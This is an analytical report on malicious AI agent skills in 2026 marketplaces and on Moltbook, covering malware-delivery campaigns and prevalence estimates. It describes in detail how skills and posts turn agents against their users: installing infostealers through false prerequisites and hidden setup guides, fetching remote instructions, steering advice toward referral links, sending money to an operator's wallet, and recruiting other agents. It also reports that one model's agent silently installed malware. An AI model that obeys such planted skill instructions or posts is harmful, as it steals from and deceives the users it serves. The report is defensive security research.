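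Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that ESET also saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. The marketplaces were growing quickly, and Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills when they repeated their collection later in 2026. With that growth, the number of malicious skills would rise even if the malicious share stayed the same, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that skills had become more dangerous on average.

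In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported that the company's latest analysis covered 35,878 skills. People and organisations had submitted them, and they may well submit files they already suspect, which would raise the malicious share. Marketplaces also send skills for routine scanning, which would lower it. The malicious share among submissions therefore can't be read as the rate on any marketplace.

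*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a November report by the security company Acronis. In work published the same month, Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 ClawHub skills. If all 575 of Acronis's skills had been in that collection, they would have made up about 0.7% of it. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups worked from different lists and ClawHub may have already removed many of the 575.

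### Why the rates differ so much

| Survey | Collection | Skills examined | Called malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, early February | Its own sample | – | About 17% |
| Koi Security | ClawHub, about February 1 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| VirusTotal | OpenClaw skills, February 2 | Over 3,016 | 314 from one account | About 10% |
| Straiker | ClawHub, early 2026 | 3,505 | 71 | 2.0% |
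| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub to February 3, and the skills.sh top 100 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | skillsmp.com, February 12 | 17,022 | 83 | 0.49% |
| ESET, via Expert Insights | First half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.33% |
| Liu and colleagues | skillsmp.com and skills.rest, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The choice of marketplace matters because attackers go where people install skills, which for OpenClaw users usually means ClawHub. An index such as skillsmp.com also gathers many skills that programmers wrote for their own projects and never promoted. These skills add to the total but are of little interest to attackers.

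The date of the count had an especially large effect on the share of malicious skills measured on ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the number of new skills per day was flat until mid-January and had reached several hundred by early February. The 341 malicious skills that Koi found made up 11.9% of the marketplace then, but would have been 0.5% of the 68,096 listings that Xiong and Zhang counted in July. A single campaign can therefore produce a high rate that lasts only until the marketplace grows or moderators remove the skills.

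Different definitions account for much of the remaining variation between counts. In Liu and colleagues' collection, 4.4% of skills count if a suspicious pattern is enough, 0.8% if the skill must also behave suspiciously when run, and 0.16% if two reviewers must agree that it is malicious. An earlier study that they cite flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky. All these figures can be correct, but they should not all be reported as rates of malicious skills.

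Surveys also use different totals to calculate the share of skills that are malicious. Some include every skill ever uploaded, even those that moderators removed within hours, while others include only current listings. Some also count each version or copy separately, which can change the result severalfold because attackers often publish the same skill under many names.

### The claim that one skill in five is malicious

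The claim that one in five ClawHub skills is malicious most likely comes from Bitdefender, since no other survey here found a similar share. Bitdefender's figure was about 17%, which is closer to one in six, and it covered only the skills the company analysed in a single week at the height of the early campaign.

Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills does not show that one in five skills was malicious, because that share would require a total of 5,920. Snyk found fewer than 4,000 skills in ClawHub's entire history up to February 3, and Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings in March, so ClawHub must have passed 5,920 in between. But dividing Antiy's number by the listings at that point would compare all the malicious skills ever uploaded with only the skills still on offer. Antiy's count is 3.5% of the March total, and even this overstates the share of malicious skills among those users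 could install, because ClawHub had already removed some of the 1,184.

The estimate that one in five skills is malicious may have been roughly right for some samples in the first week of February, but no good evidence supports it for ClawHub later in the year or for skills in general.

### The risk for a user with 20 skills

Even when the rate of malicious skills is low, a user's risk grows with each skill installed. If a share *p* of all skills is malicious and a user picks 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are safe is (1 − *p*)^20, so the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20.

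At Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16%, this gives a chance of about 3%. The chance is about 6% at ESET's rate of 0.33%, and about 33% at a rate of 2%, which is close to what Snyk and Straiker found on ClawHub. At Koi's rate of 11.9%, it would be 92%.

However, users search for something they need and tend to choose from the top of the list rather than installing skills at random. Downloads are concentrated in a small share of skills, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. A user who sticks to well-known skills should face a much lower risk than the calculation suggests.

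Other users face a higher risk. The 314 malicious skills from one account included tools for analysing cryptocurrencies, tracking finances and following social media, so someone looking for a cryptocurrency tool that week was far more likely to come across a malicious skill than someone who wanted a weather forecast. The template actor's 85 brand names would likewise have drawn in people searching for a product they already used.

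The choices aren't independent either. Someone who trusts one publisher may install five of its skills, all safe or all harmful. The calculation also ignores updates. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August, describes attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials.

### Why downloads don't show how many victims there are

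The attackers in TechRadar's report were behind a family of skills with 1.7 million downloads. The security company Zenity uncovered the family during research in which it ran skills in a contained environment to see what they did (Zenity, 2026). The download count is not a count of victims, because the attackers added the harmful code later and some of the downloads may have been of a harmless version.

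Download counts also include far more than first-time installs. One user may download a skill on several machines or fetch every update, and researchers and scanning services download skills by the thousand. Attackers can also raise the count to make a skill look popular. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that download figures can be inflated, and saw malicious skills with significant counts before ClawHub removed them.

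Even a real installation leads to theft only if the agent uses the skill, the harmful step works on that computer, and there is something worth taking. Download counts can also be too low, because they leave out copies that people get from GitHub or from one another. Counting victims would require evidence from the affected machines or the attackers' servers, which none of these marketplace surveys collected.

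## How attackers planted malicious skills: reported campaigns

### ClawHavoc

The first large campaign reached ClawHub on January 27, 2026. Two teams found it separately. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a first wave of 28 skills between January 27 and 29, and a much larger one between January 31 and February 2. Koi (2026) checked every skill on ClawHub and named the campaign ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent belonging to Koi researcher Oren Yomtov narrates the report, and Yomtov validated each finding.

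The attackers reached users by publishing many skills under useful-sounding names. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to the ClawHavoc campaign. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket and 17 skills that claimed to connect to Google services such as Gmail. OpenSourceMalware traced 354 of the 386 skills on its own list to one account, which repeatedly published the same few skills, including an auto-updater that appeared 28 times, with random letters added to their names.

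Another 29 skills imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line program, often with a misspelling such as "clawwhub" or "cllawhub". This trick, known as typosquatting, catches people who mistype a name or don't look at it closely. It seems to have worked better than the promise of trading profits. OpenSourceMalware counted over 3,000 downloads for the ClawHub imitations and over 1,000 for the Yahoo Finance copies, the next most popular group. The account behind them had almost 7,000 downloads in total, about 20 per skill.

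Most of the skills relied on a false prerequisite. Their documentation, which looked professional and ran to 500 lines or more in the first wave, claimed that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program. Windows users had to download it from GitHub, and Mac users had to copy a command from a web page into the Terminal. Either step installed malware. The skill's own folder contained no malware, so antivirus software had little to find. When VirusTotal examined one of the Yahoo Finance skills, no antivirus engine flagged the package, but 16 flagged the Mac program that its instructions ultimately installed.

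Koi, VirusTotal and Trend Micro, another security company, identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Besides passwords and wallets, it steals Telegram sessions and documents. OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was probably a new strain of a different infostealer, NovaStealer. The Windows program was a trojan that could record keystrokes.

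This was ordinary malware delivered in a new way. Trend Micro found that the Mac version did not even collect .env files, the settings files where agent users often keep their access keys for language models.

Koi treated six skills as separate from the main campaign. Three were trading tools that required a fake authentication program. OpenSourceMalware counts them in the first wave of the same campaign, which seems right, since they fetched their Mac malware from the same server. The other three made more use of the agent. Two were Polymarket skills that worked as advertised, but whenever the agent searched for a market, a line of code hidden among hundreds of others gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The third, a supposed weather tool called *rankaj*, read the agent's credentials file and sent its contents to an outside address.

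The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub at the time let anyone upload a skill by default. In response to the attacks, OpenClaw added a way for users to report suspicious skills, but the attackers kept publishing. By February 16, Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills, and the lures had spread to PDF tools, coding agents and fake security scanners.

Koi's total and OpenSourceMalware's 386 can't be added together because many skills appear on both lists. None of these counts comes with a figure for how many people were robbed or how much money was taken.

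### Two skills without conventional malware

In response to the February reports, ClawHub began scanning new skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Three of them delivered infostealers the way earlier campaigns had. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for charting share prices, and reused ClawHavoc's false prerequisite with a new server and a different infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of these and given no verdict on the other. The third skill downloaded Atomic Stealer from the original ClawHavoc server, which was still running more than three months after researchers exposed it.

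The other two contained nothing an antivirus engine would recognise. The publisher of *money-radar* presented it as an adviser on brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The skill's instructions required the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's website at the start of each use. The list gave the publisher's referral link for each of about 60 products in eight categories, and the agent had to use those links in its answers.

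So someone in Hong Kong who asked for a good broker would get a recommendation from the publisher's list, presented as their own assistant's advice. Unit 42 compares this with older affiliate fraud, in which the attacker intercepts a link the victim already intended to click. Here the skill also produced the advice that led to the click. The publisher could change the products or links at any time by editing the list, without publishing a new version for ClawHub to scan or the user to approve.

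The skill is less clearly malicious than an infostealer. Many honest comparison sites depend on referral fees, and SKILL.md mentioned, in Chinese, that the links tracked referrals. Unit 42 doesn't show that the products were bad or that any user lost money. But few users read SKILL.md, and someone who asks an agent for advice expects it to act in their interest. The website is also a poor source of links to banks because, according to Unit 42, it had earlier appeared in campaigns that trick visitors into pasting harmful commands.

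The second skill, *letssendit*, had agents pool SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token called SENDIT before passing any on to them. The token would then go on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.

The order of buying matters because a formula called a bonding curve raises the token's price with every purchase. Suppose the first token costs one cent and each one after it costs one cent more. The operator buys the first 100 for $50.50. Outsiders buy the next 200 for $401, which raises the price to $3. The operator sells 100 tokens back along the same curve for $250.50, a profit of $200. If the outsiders then sell all of theirs, they get back $201 and lose $200, the same amount the operator gained.

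Unit 42 calls the skill a novel documented case of an attacker using a network of agents for a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders drive up a price and sell to latecomers. However, its evidence only shows what the skill's instructions were designed to do. It doesn't include the number of agents involved, the amount of money collected or a record of any completed sale. The scheme put the agents' owners at risk as well as outside buyers, because the owners' money was in a stranger's wallet.

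OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. A scanner that looks for file theft or remote control would probably not have flagged either of the financial skills, because they did harm by making the agent serve interests other than the user's.

### The Paperclip clones

In July 2026 an attacker published harmless copies of popular skills supplied by the makers of Paperclip, a widely used AI tool, and altered the copies once they had an audience. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign almost day by day.

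On July 2 the attacker registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names similar to Paperclip's, and copied the tool's entire source code there. By July 5 the copied skills were listed on skills.sh with their text still identical to the original, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The next day the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository, and on July 11 altered the skills themselves. The skills ranked eighth on the site's trending list that day.

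The alteration exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main files still described legitimate tasks. The attacker put the harmful step in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills referred the agent to one another and eventually to this guide, so a reviewer could read all of one skill and find nothing wrong. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported version and steered agents away from the real one.

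An agent that followed the guide downloaded and ran an infostealer. On a Mac or Linux computer, this program searched 127 places for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services, code repositories and AI coding tools. It sent what it found to the attacker, and a step in the setup instructions then deleted the program. On July 30 the attacker added a way to start the theft automatically during installation.

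The same attacker also uploaded malicious packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, with much less success. Amazon's scanning service and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first package in under two hours, and Mańkowski reported the second within one hour. But the altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, until Zenity noticed them late on August 1 while preparing a talk for the Black Hat security conference. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

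By then skills.sh showed over 1.7 million installs for the whole family. Zenity stresses that this figure is the sum of each skill's installs, not the number of users. Individual skills showed close to 300,000 installs each, so if people tended to install the family together, about 300,000 installations of the family would account for nearly the whole total. Zenity doesn't explain how a copy gained thousands of installs within three days of the attacker's first activity. Zenity's test agents received the working infostealer, so the skills were dangerous even if the install count was not a good measure of that danger.

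### TrojanPony

The latest of these campaigns targets Windows users of Claude Code and similar coding agents. The security company AIR Security published its findings on November 26, 2026, and named the campaign TrojanPony. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of well-known skills such as *ponytail*, *agents-council* and *andrej-karpathy-skills* since July.

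The copies worked like the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them. They also contained a genuine but renamed updater from the text editor Notepad++. The updater had a valid digital signature, but when it started, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had placed beside it. That file installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which survives restarts and downloads further components, including one that steals credentials. One copy started this process during installation, and the copy of *agents-council* started it every time the agent used the skill.

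AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware on November 26. Reports often shorten this to 487 affected skills, but the breakdown in IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows a more mixed group:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies ("forks") of the malicious skills under other accounts | 413 |
| Fake PC versions of the video game GTA VI | 51 |
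| Real projects that the attacker had broken into | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

The 20 real projects all belonged to one developer. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to them, along with an automated task that sent the projects' stored secrets to a Telegram chat. This comes close to a cycle in which stolen credentials give attackers new places to steal more. However, the attacker still had to spread the malware, which did not propagate by itself. It is also unclear whether the token came from someone who had installed one of the skills.

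Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that a fake *ponytail* skill was still on skills.sh on November 29, with passes from three security scanners, including one from the security company Socket. On December 7, Socket published *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026), which mapped a campaign about seven times the size of the one AIR reported. Socket's count covers fake software downloads in general, so it doesn't mean that there were seven times as many malicious skills. It suggests that skills were one of several lures used to spread MopsStealer.

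The same is true of another campaign from 2026. The security company Island reports more than 800 fake skills and MCP servers from a group that had targeted developers through fake GitHub projects for years.

### Steps that recur across the campaigns

Nearly all of these attackers started by imitating a program, brand or well-known skill that people already wanted. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

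The attackers also borrowed or faked signs that their copies could be trusted. The Paperclip clones collected installs while they were harmless. Five of the TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect the attacker inflated that number. Breaking into a real project gave the attacker an established reputation. One of the 20 had about 3,300 stars. A skill that became popular within days deserves particular suspicion.

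Several attackers changed what a skill did after a marketplace or a user had accepted it. The Paperclip attacker edited the skills' files. The publisher of *money-radar* could change its list without editing the skill, because the agent fetched the list afresh each time. Some ClawHavoc skills sent Mac users to a page on a public text-sharing site, where the attackers could replace the malware without changing the skill. ClawHub's rule that nobody can alter a published version helps against the first method but not the other two, because their harmful part was never in the package.

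Removal often came late and was incomplete. Trend Micro found that ClawHavoc skills no longer available on ClawHub were still in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository, and that copies had reached skillsmp.com and skills.sh. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* also reports that some malicious skills escaped the clean-up. In March, the security company JFrog exposed one of the five skills Unit 42 reported, yet users could still download it in mid-May. TrojanPony's original GitHub account is gone, but the 413 forks (copies of the repository) belong to other accounts and remained online.

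Unit 42 found that some of the early auto-updater skills also set up a recurring job on users' computers that kept contacting the attacker after the skill was removed.

### Which attacks needed a person

In the main ClawHavoc campaign, the attackers wrote instructions that a person or an agent could follow. Koi describes users pasting the command themselves, while Unit 42 describes the early skills as instructing the agent to run it. When Trend Micro tested how agents responded, the result depended on the model. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped, while one using GPT-4o either installed the fake program silently or kept urging the user to install it.

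Even when the agent complied, someone still had to type the Mac's password into a fake dialogue box displayed by the malware. The malware then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, which Trend Micro points out many OpenClaw users might already have granted. Both models are now old, and the test is too small to show how current agents would behave.

The other attacks asked less of the user:

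| Attack | What the person did | What followed without further help |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc, main campaign | Installed the skill, usually ran the false prerequisite, typed a password | The infostealer collected and sent the data |
| Hidden code in the Polymarket skills and *rankaj* | Installed and used the skill | The attacker gained remote control or credentials |
| *money-radar* | Asked for financial advice | The agent fetched the list and recommended paid links |
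| *letssendit* | Installed the skill and gave the agent a funded wallet | The agent sent money to the operator |
| Paperclip clones | Installed the skill and had the agent set up Paperclip | The agent ran the infostealer |
| TrojanPony | Installed or used a fake skill on Windows | The trojan installed itself |

A warning against pasting unknown commands would have stopped many of the ClawHavoc infections. It would not have helped with the other attacks in the table, where the user only installed a skill and used it for its stated purpose. *money-radar* is a partial exception, because the user had to click a link and open an account before the publisher earned anything.

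An attack can also start with an agent and rely on a person to complete it. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT each found malicious repositories while looking for a new skill and gave the user the installation instructions.

### Who has confirmed the reports

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi's report introduces its scanning tool, and the Trend Micro and Unit 42 reports recommend their companies' products. The companies therefore have a reason to make the threat sound large, though that doesn't mean the malware isn't real. Koi and Unit 42 also shouldn't count as independent sources, since Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now lists Koi's product among its own.

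Of the reported campaigns, ClawHavoc is supported by the strongest evidence. OpenSourceMalware and Koi found it separately, VirusTotal confirmed hundreds of malicious skills from a single account, and Trend Micro analysed the malware. Other notices add less evidence than they seem to. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), for example, passed on a warning from researchers and was not a separate investigation. The exact number of malicious skills is less certain than the campaign's existence, because OpenSourceMalware's total of 386 includes at least one skill that it marked as not malicious.

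Outside reports to PyPI support Zenity's claim that the attacker behind the Paperclip clones was distributing infostealers, and archived copies of skills.sh show the skills trending. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats Zenity's install figure with the same caution about unique victims. OpenClaw deleted the five skills Unit 42 reported, which shows that the marketplace accepted the complaint, but no outside group has confirmed whether the two financial schemes made money, or how much.

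MopsStealer is also documented outside AIR's report. ThreatFox's *MopsStealer*, an entry in a public malware database run by the threat-sharing project abuse.ch, records it from October 18, more than five weeks before AIR published. The entry doesn't connect it with skills. The main evidence for that link is AIR's analysis and the listing that Zahn found still online. The developer with the 20 hijacked repositories is the only specific victim reported in any of the four campaigns.

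## Skills promoted and passed on by agents: observations from live networks

In most of the known campaigns, a person went looking for a skill and picked a bad one. An agent can also pick up a skill from another agent, in a sequence like this:

1. A scheduled check-in starts, and the agent fetches new posts from a forum such as Moltbook.
2. The agent reads a post in which another account recommends a skill, and treats it as useful advice.
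3. It installs the skill.
4. The skill uses the access it inherits, for example to send the user's credentials to an attacker.
5. The agent recommends the skill in a post of its own, which other agents read at their next check-in.

If agents kept repeating the whole sequence, the skill would spread like a computer worm. Researchers have seen agents on a live network read strangers' posts and act on them, and have found skills that contain instructions for agents to recruit others. But none of the cases below documents an agent that installed a malicious skill because another agent recommended it and then passed it on.

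### Getting strangers' agents to follow a link

An agent usually joins Moltbook by installing a skill. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that this skill encourages the agent to set up a check-in every 30 minutes. At each check-in, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook and follows it. The file suggests reading private messages every time, reading the feed every few hours, and posting whenever the agent has something to share. So the agent already has a skill for following instructions from an outside server, and Moltbook can change those instructions at any time.

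The Zenity researchers wanted to know whether a post could make other people's agents do something. They chose a harmless action, visiting a web page that logged the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

They first published a handwritten post on Moltbook, which brought a few visits before newer posts buried it. A modified version got no upvotes or comments, so they started testing drafts privately. They saved a copy of Moltbook's newest posts, replaced one with their own draft, and had test agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude models read the copy. The agents largely ignored crude prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Stories that ended in an open question did better, as did posts about agents' settings, check-ins and skills.

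The team then posted on Moltbook again, this time from several accounts that upvoted one another's posts. The posts proposed an "agent mesh" that would help agents coordinate. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries. Other accounts began publishing variations of the posts.

This is the best live evidence for the start of the sequence, but the headline number is less exact than it looks because IP addresses don't match agents one to one. A laptop that moves between networks can appear as two visitors, and several agents on one server can appear as one. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 agents in its results but only "hundreds" in its conclusion. It says the map shows only agents but doesn't explain how it excluded people or automated link checkers.

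Opening a link is also a much smaller step than installing a skill. The reposts come closest to one agent passing on another's recommendation, but they contained no skill and may have come from spam bots, which were common on the site.

### bob-p2p and the invented agent

On February 17, 2026, Straiker reported a campaign that combined a ClawHub skill with a persona on Moltbook. Somalkar and Regalado (2026) describe in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* how an account called BobVonNeumann presented itself as an AI agent and recommended its own skills to other agents. The same operator published those skills on ClawHub as 26medias.

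The main skill, *bob-p2p-beta*, was presented as a marketplace where agents could buy access to online services. Its instructions were to store the private key to the user's Solana wallet in an unencrypted file, buy a token called $BOB, and send all payments through the operator's servers. Anyone with the key could spend everything in the wallet, so the user risked losing far more than the price of the tokens.

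A second skill, *runware*, offered image generation. Straiker thinks it was meant to give the account a record of harmless work before the scam skill appeared. That is a guess about the operator's motive, and Straiker's report describes the skill inconsistently, as seemingly benign in one place and potentially malicious in another.

Straiker argues that a person was behind the character because someone had to fund the wallets, rent the servers, launch the token and open a developer account on ClawHub. Not all of this is convincing, since a program can create a wallet. The payment records are better evidence, because the wallet that created $BOB also funded the payment server's wallet, which ties the token and the server to one operator. The token's date also points to a person. Straiker dates the token to December 1, 2024, almost a year before the first version of OpenClaw, so no OpenClaw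 agent can have launched it.

There is much less evidence that the skill spread from agent to agent. In SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*, Regalado says the compromise spread "laterally through automated agent collaboration", with no further human involvement. The article also states that agents installed the skill, but neither it nor Straiker's own report identifies an agent that did so, gives a number of installations or names a victim. Straiker's report says only that agents "may" install skills without human oversight.

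Judging by the few figures in the report, the scheme seems to have attracted little business. One of the two payment servers was offline, and the other listed no services for sale. The total value of all $BOB tokens was about $2,400. Some agents may still have installed the skill and exposed a key, but the report contains no evidence of this.

### Posts that ask the agent to build the skill

An attacker on Moltbook may not need a marketplace to spread a malicious skill. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that posted an emotional story about a mistreated agent that took revenge by giving away its owner's cryptocurrency key. The story drew other agents to the account's other posts, some of which contained text formatted to look like system instructions. This text told agents to create a skill that transfers cryptocurrency without asking the user to confirm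 the payment.

This would bypass ClawHub's scanners, because the agent would write the malicious skill itself. Zenity did not verify whether any agent wrote one. In the replies, several agents, or the people running them, explained how the attack worked and warned others not to process the post.

### Skills that tell agents to recruit

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026) describes two skills written to spread or persist. Its clearest example of what the company calls a "semantic worm" is *wake-up*, which invited agents to join a "collective consciousness". Its SKILL.md file contained instructions for the agent to recruit others. When a new agent registered, the skill's server recorded which agent had referred it and stored these records under the label "infections".

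The skill also installed its own HEARTBEAT.md and had the agent process it every four hours. Each time, the agent fetched new instructions and sent text fragments to the server. VirusTotal thought the skill was probably an art project or a social experiment, but worried that the design makes an agent put spreading the skill ahead of its main tasks. Inside a company, such an agent could start recommending unverified software to staff or to other agents.

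The other skill, *devinism*, was presented as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its page had instructions for users to run an installer, which copied the skill into the agent's skills folder. The installer also added reminders to two startup files, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, where they could remain after the skill was removed.

Each skill has part of what a worm needs. *wake-up* could recruit other agents and keep the agent returning for instructions. *devinism* could survive deletion, but VirusTotal doesn't describe a step in which one agent passes it to another. VirusTotal read the skills and explained what they would do, but it doesn't report how many agents installed either one or whether any agent recruited another.

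### ClawSwarm and paid referrals

ClawSwarm offers agents money for recruiting other agents. Its skill registers the agent with an outside network where agents can do tasks for HBAR, the currency of the Hedera network. According to a copy of the skill's text on the site Implexa, an agent earns 10 HBAR for each agent it refers, once the new agent has registered and posted an introduction. It earns another 25 HBAR for mentioning ClawSwarm on other platforms.

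The registration script takes the agent's name from files in its workspace, sends it to the network, and saves the resulting login on the user's computer. The agent is then supposed to fetch a personalised set of instructions every 30 minutes and follow them. *ClawSwarm*, the ClawHub marketplace's security audit of the skill, treats this as the most serious problem because whoever runs the server can give each agent different orders after the user has installed the skill.

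Security scans of ClawSwarm gave conflicting results. In the audit, all 65 antivirus vendors rated it clean, while NVIDIA's scanner raised six concerns, including two high-severity ones about the remote instructions. On an April 2026 ClawHub listing, VirusTotal's overall verdict and the result from OpenClaw's own scanner were both "suspicious". The antivirus engines had no malware to detect because the risk comes from instructions the server may later send the agent.

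ClawSwarm's skill openly has agents join an outside network, and ClawHub advises users to install it only if they want that, so it is hard to call malicious on the present evidence. Moltbook's own skill also has agents follow instructions from a server. The main difference is that ClawSwarm pays for recruits, which gives an agent looking for ways to earn money a reason to advertise it. The April listing recorded no current or past installations, although that would not include copies from other sites.

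Taken together, the cases support the early steps of the sequence much better than the later ones:

| Case | What researchers observed | What they inferred or could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's test links | Visits from over 1,000 IP addresses, and reposts by other accounts | That each address was an agent, and that an agent would also install a skill |
| bob-p2p | The posts, both skills, the token and the linked wallets | Installation by other agents, theft and onward spread |
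| Wallet-theft posts on Moltbook | Hidden instructions to create a skill, and warnings in the replies | Whether any agent created the skill |
| *wake-up* | Instructions to recruit, and a system for counting referrals | Whether any agent recruited another |
| *devinism* | An installer that writes to startup files | How many agents it changed, and whether any passed it on |
| ClawSwarm | Payment offers for referrals, and remote instructions every 30 minutes | Whether agents joined because another agent referred them |

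### How much of Moltbook's content was malicious

Several studies have measured how often an agent on Moltbook would come across hostile text. Their results range from about 1.5% to 18%, although all of them cover the site's first weeks.

Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, collected 19,802 posts from January 28 to 31, nearly half of everything on the site at the time. Of these, 506 (2.6%) contained embedded instructions meant for agents. The report's main example asked readers to upvote the post and follow an account, which is a nuisance but not theft. One account, *thehackerman*, wrote 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates. Another account posted 17 of the 28 comments that contained ready-made commands for agents to run.

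Riegler and Gautam counted attempts at such manipulation but didn't record how the agents that read them behaved, so their results don't support their claim that it is effective. They also describe the many silent accounts on Moltbook as a dormant botnet that prompt injections could activate, which is speculation for the same reason.

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) analyzed a much larger collection of 228,684 posts from January 28 to February 13. A language model sorted the posts into benign and not benign, then divided those that were not benign by type. People checked a sample of about 400 posts, and a security expert reviewed those the model marked as malicious.

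The study reports that 18.28% of posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious, but most of these had nothing to do with attacks on computers. Manipulative posts, which included flattery, appeals to fear and hostility towards humans, made up 12.88% of the collection. The reviewers disagreed most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too much. Another 3.7% of posts were insults or harassment. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48%, were explicitly malicious, and 181 of those were predictions that civilisation would collapse.

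Some of the malicious posts promoted skills. One advertised a "new skill" and told readers to download it into the folder of the Moltbook skill they already used. Another was a guide to becoming a "citizen" of an agent government. It told agents to install a package that, according to 10a Labs, stole access keys and added the machine to a botnet, a group of computers under an attacker's control. The study gives examples of such posts but not their total number, and did not try to measure whether any agent was compromised.

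Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 137,014 posts and comments for keywords and classified 10.07% as prompt injections. This count is also broad because it includes promotional material, and about two thirds of the cases in the initial sample were phrases that tell a model to take on another identity. A keyword search also does not reliably distinguish attacks from discussions of attacks, and agents on Moltbook often discussed security.

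Keane's paper contains errors that affect its main argument. Keane reports an injection rate of 18.85% for the initial sample of 47,735 items and explains the later fall to 10.07% by the activity of a single account. But the initial sample contained 4,209 injections, or 8.8%, so the rate rose slightly. Keane also reports that the account's share of all injections fell from 27% to 3.1%, but the account's 1,137 injections in the initial sample alone would be 8.2% of the larger total.

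| Study | Sample | Method | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Text patterns | Embedded instructions for agents | 2.6% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Language model, partly checked by people | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | The same posts | The same method, with expert review | Malicious posts only | 1.48% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Keywords | Prompt injections, including promotion | 10.07% |

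### How one spammer can change the rate

Different definitions explain most of the gap between these figures, but a few very active accounts also had a large effect. On January 31, two accounts that 10a Labs thinks belonged to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in one minute. If the study classified all of them as harmful, those two accounts published about 17% of the harmful posts.

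Of these, 1,884 contained hidden instructions to upvote and follow, much like those Riegler and Gautam found. Their sample included only 60 posts from *thehackerman*, one of the two accounts. If they had happened to collect all 1,884, their rate would have been about 11% instead of 2.6%.

The same posts may also explain why 10a Labs' malicious share (1.48%) is lower than Riegler and Gautam's (2.6%). The largest group of similar posts in 10a Labs' malicious category has only 207 members, so the model probably put most of the 1,884 posts in another category. Counting them all as malicious would raise 10a Labs' share to as much as 2.3%.

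The chance of an attack at a given check-in depends on which posts the agent fetches, so none of these percentages measures it. During the flood on January 31, an agent that read the newest posts would have seen little else, while one that read the most popular posts might have seen none of the flood.

### How many of the accounts were agents

Chains of agents recruiting one another require accounts that act without a person directing each step. Moltbook's membership numbers are a poor guide to how many such accounts exist. Tran (2026) explains in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the database leak that revealed the small number of owners also exposed about 1.5 million access tokens. Anyone with a token could post as that agent, so even a real agent's account might have carried someone else's words. People could also join the site themselves. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*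 describes how a human researcher posed as a bot and found mainly spam and scams.

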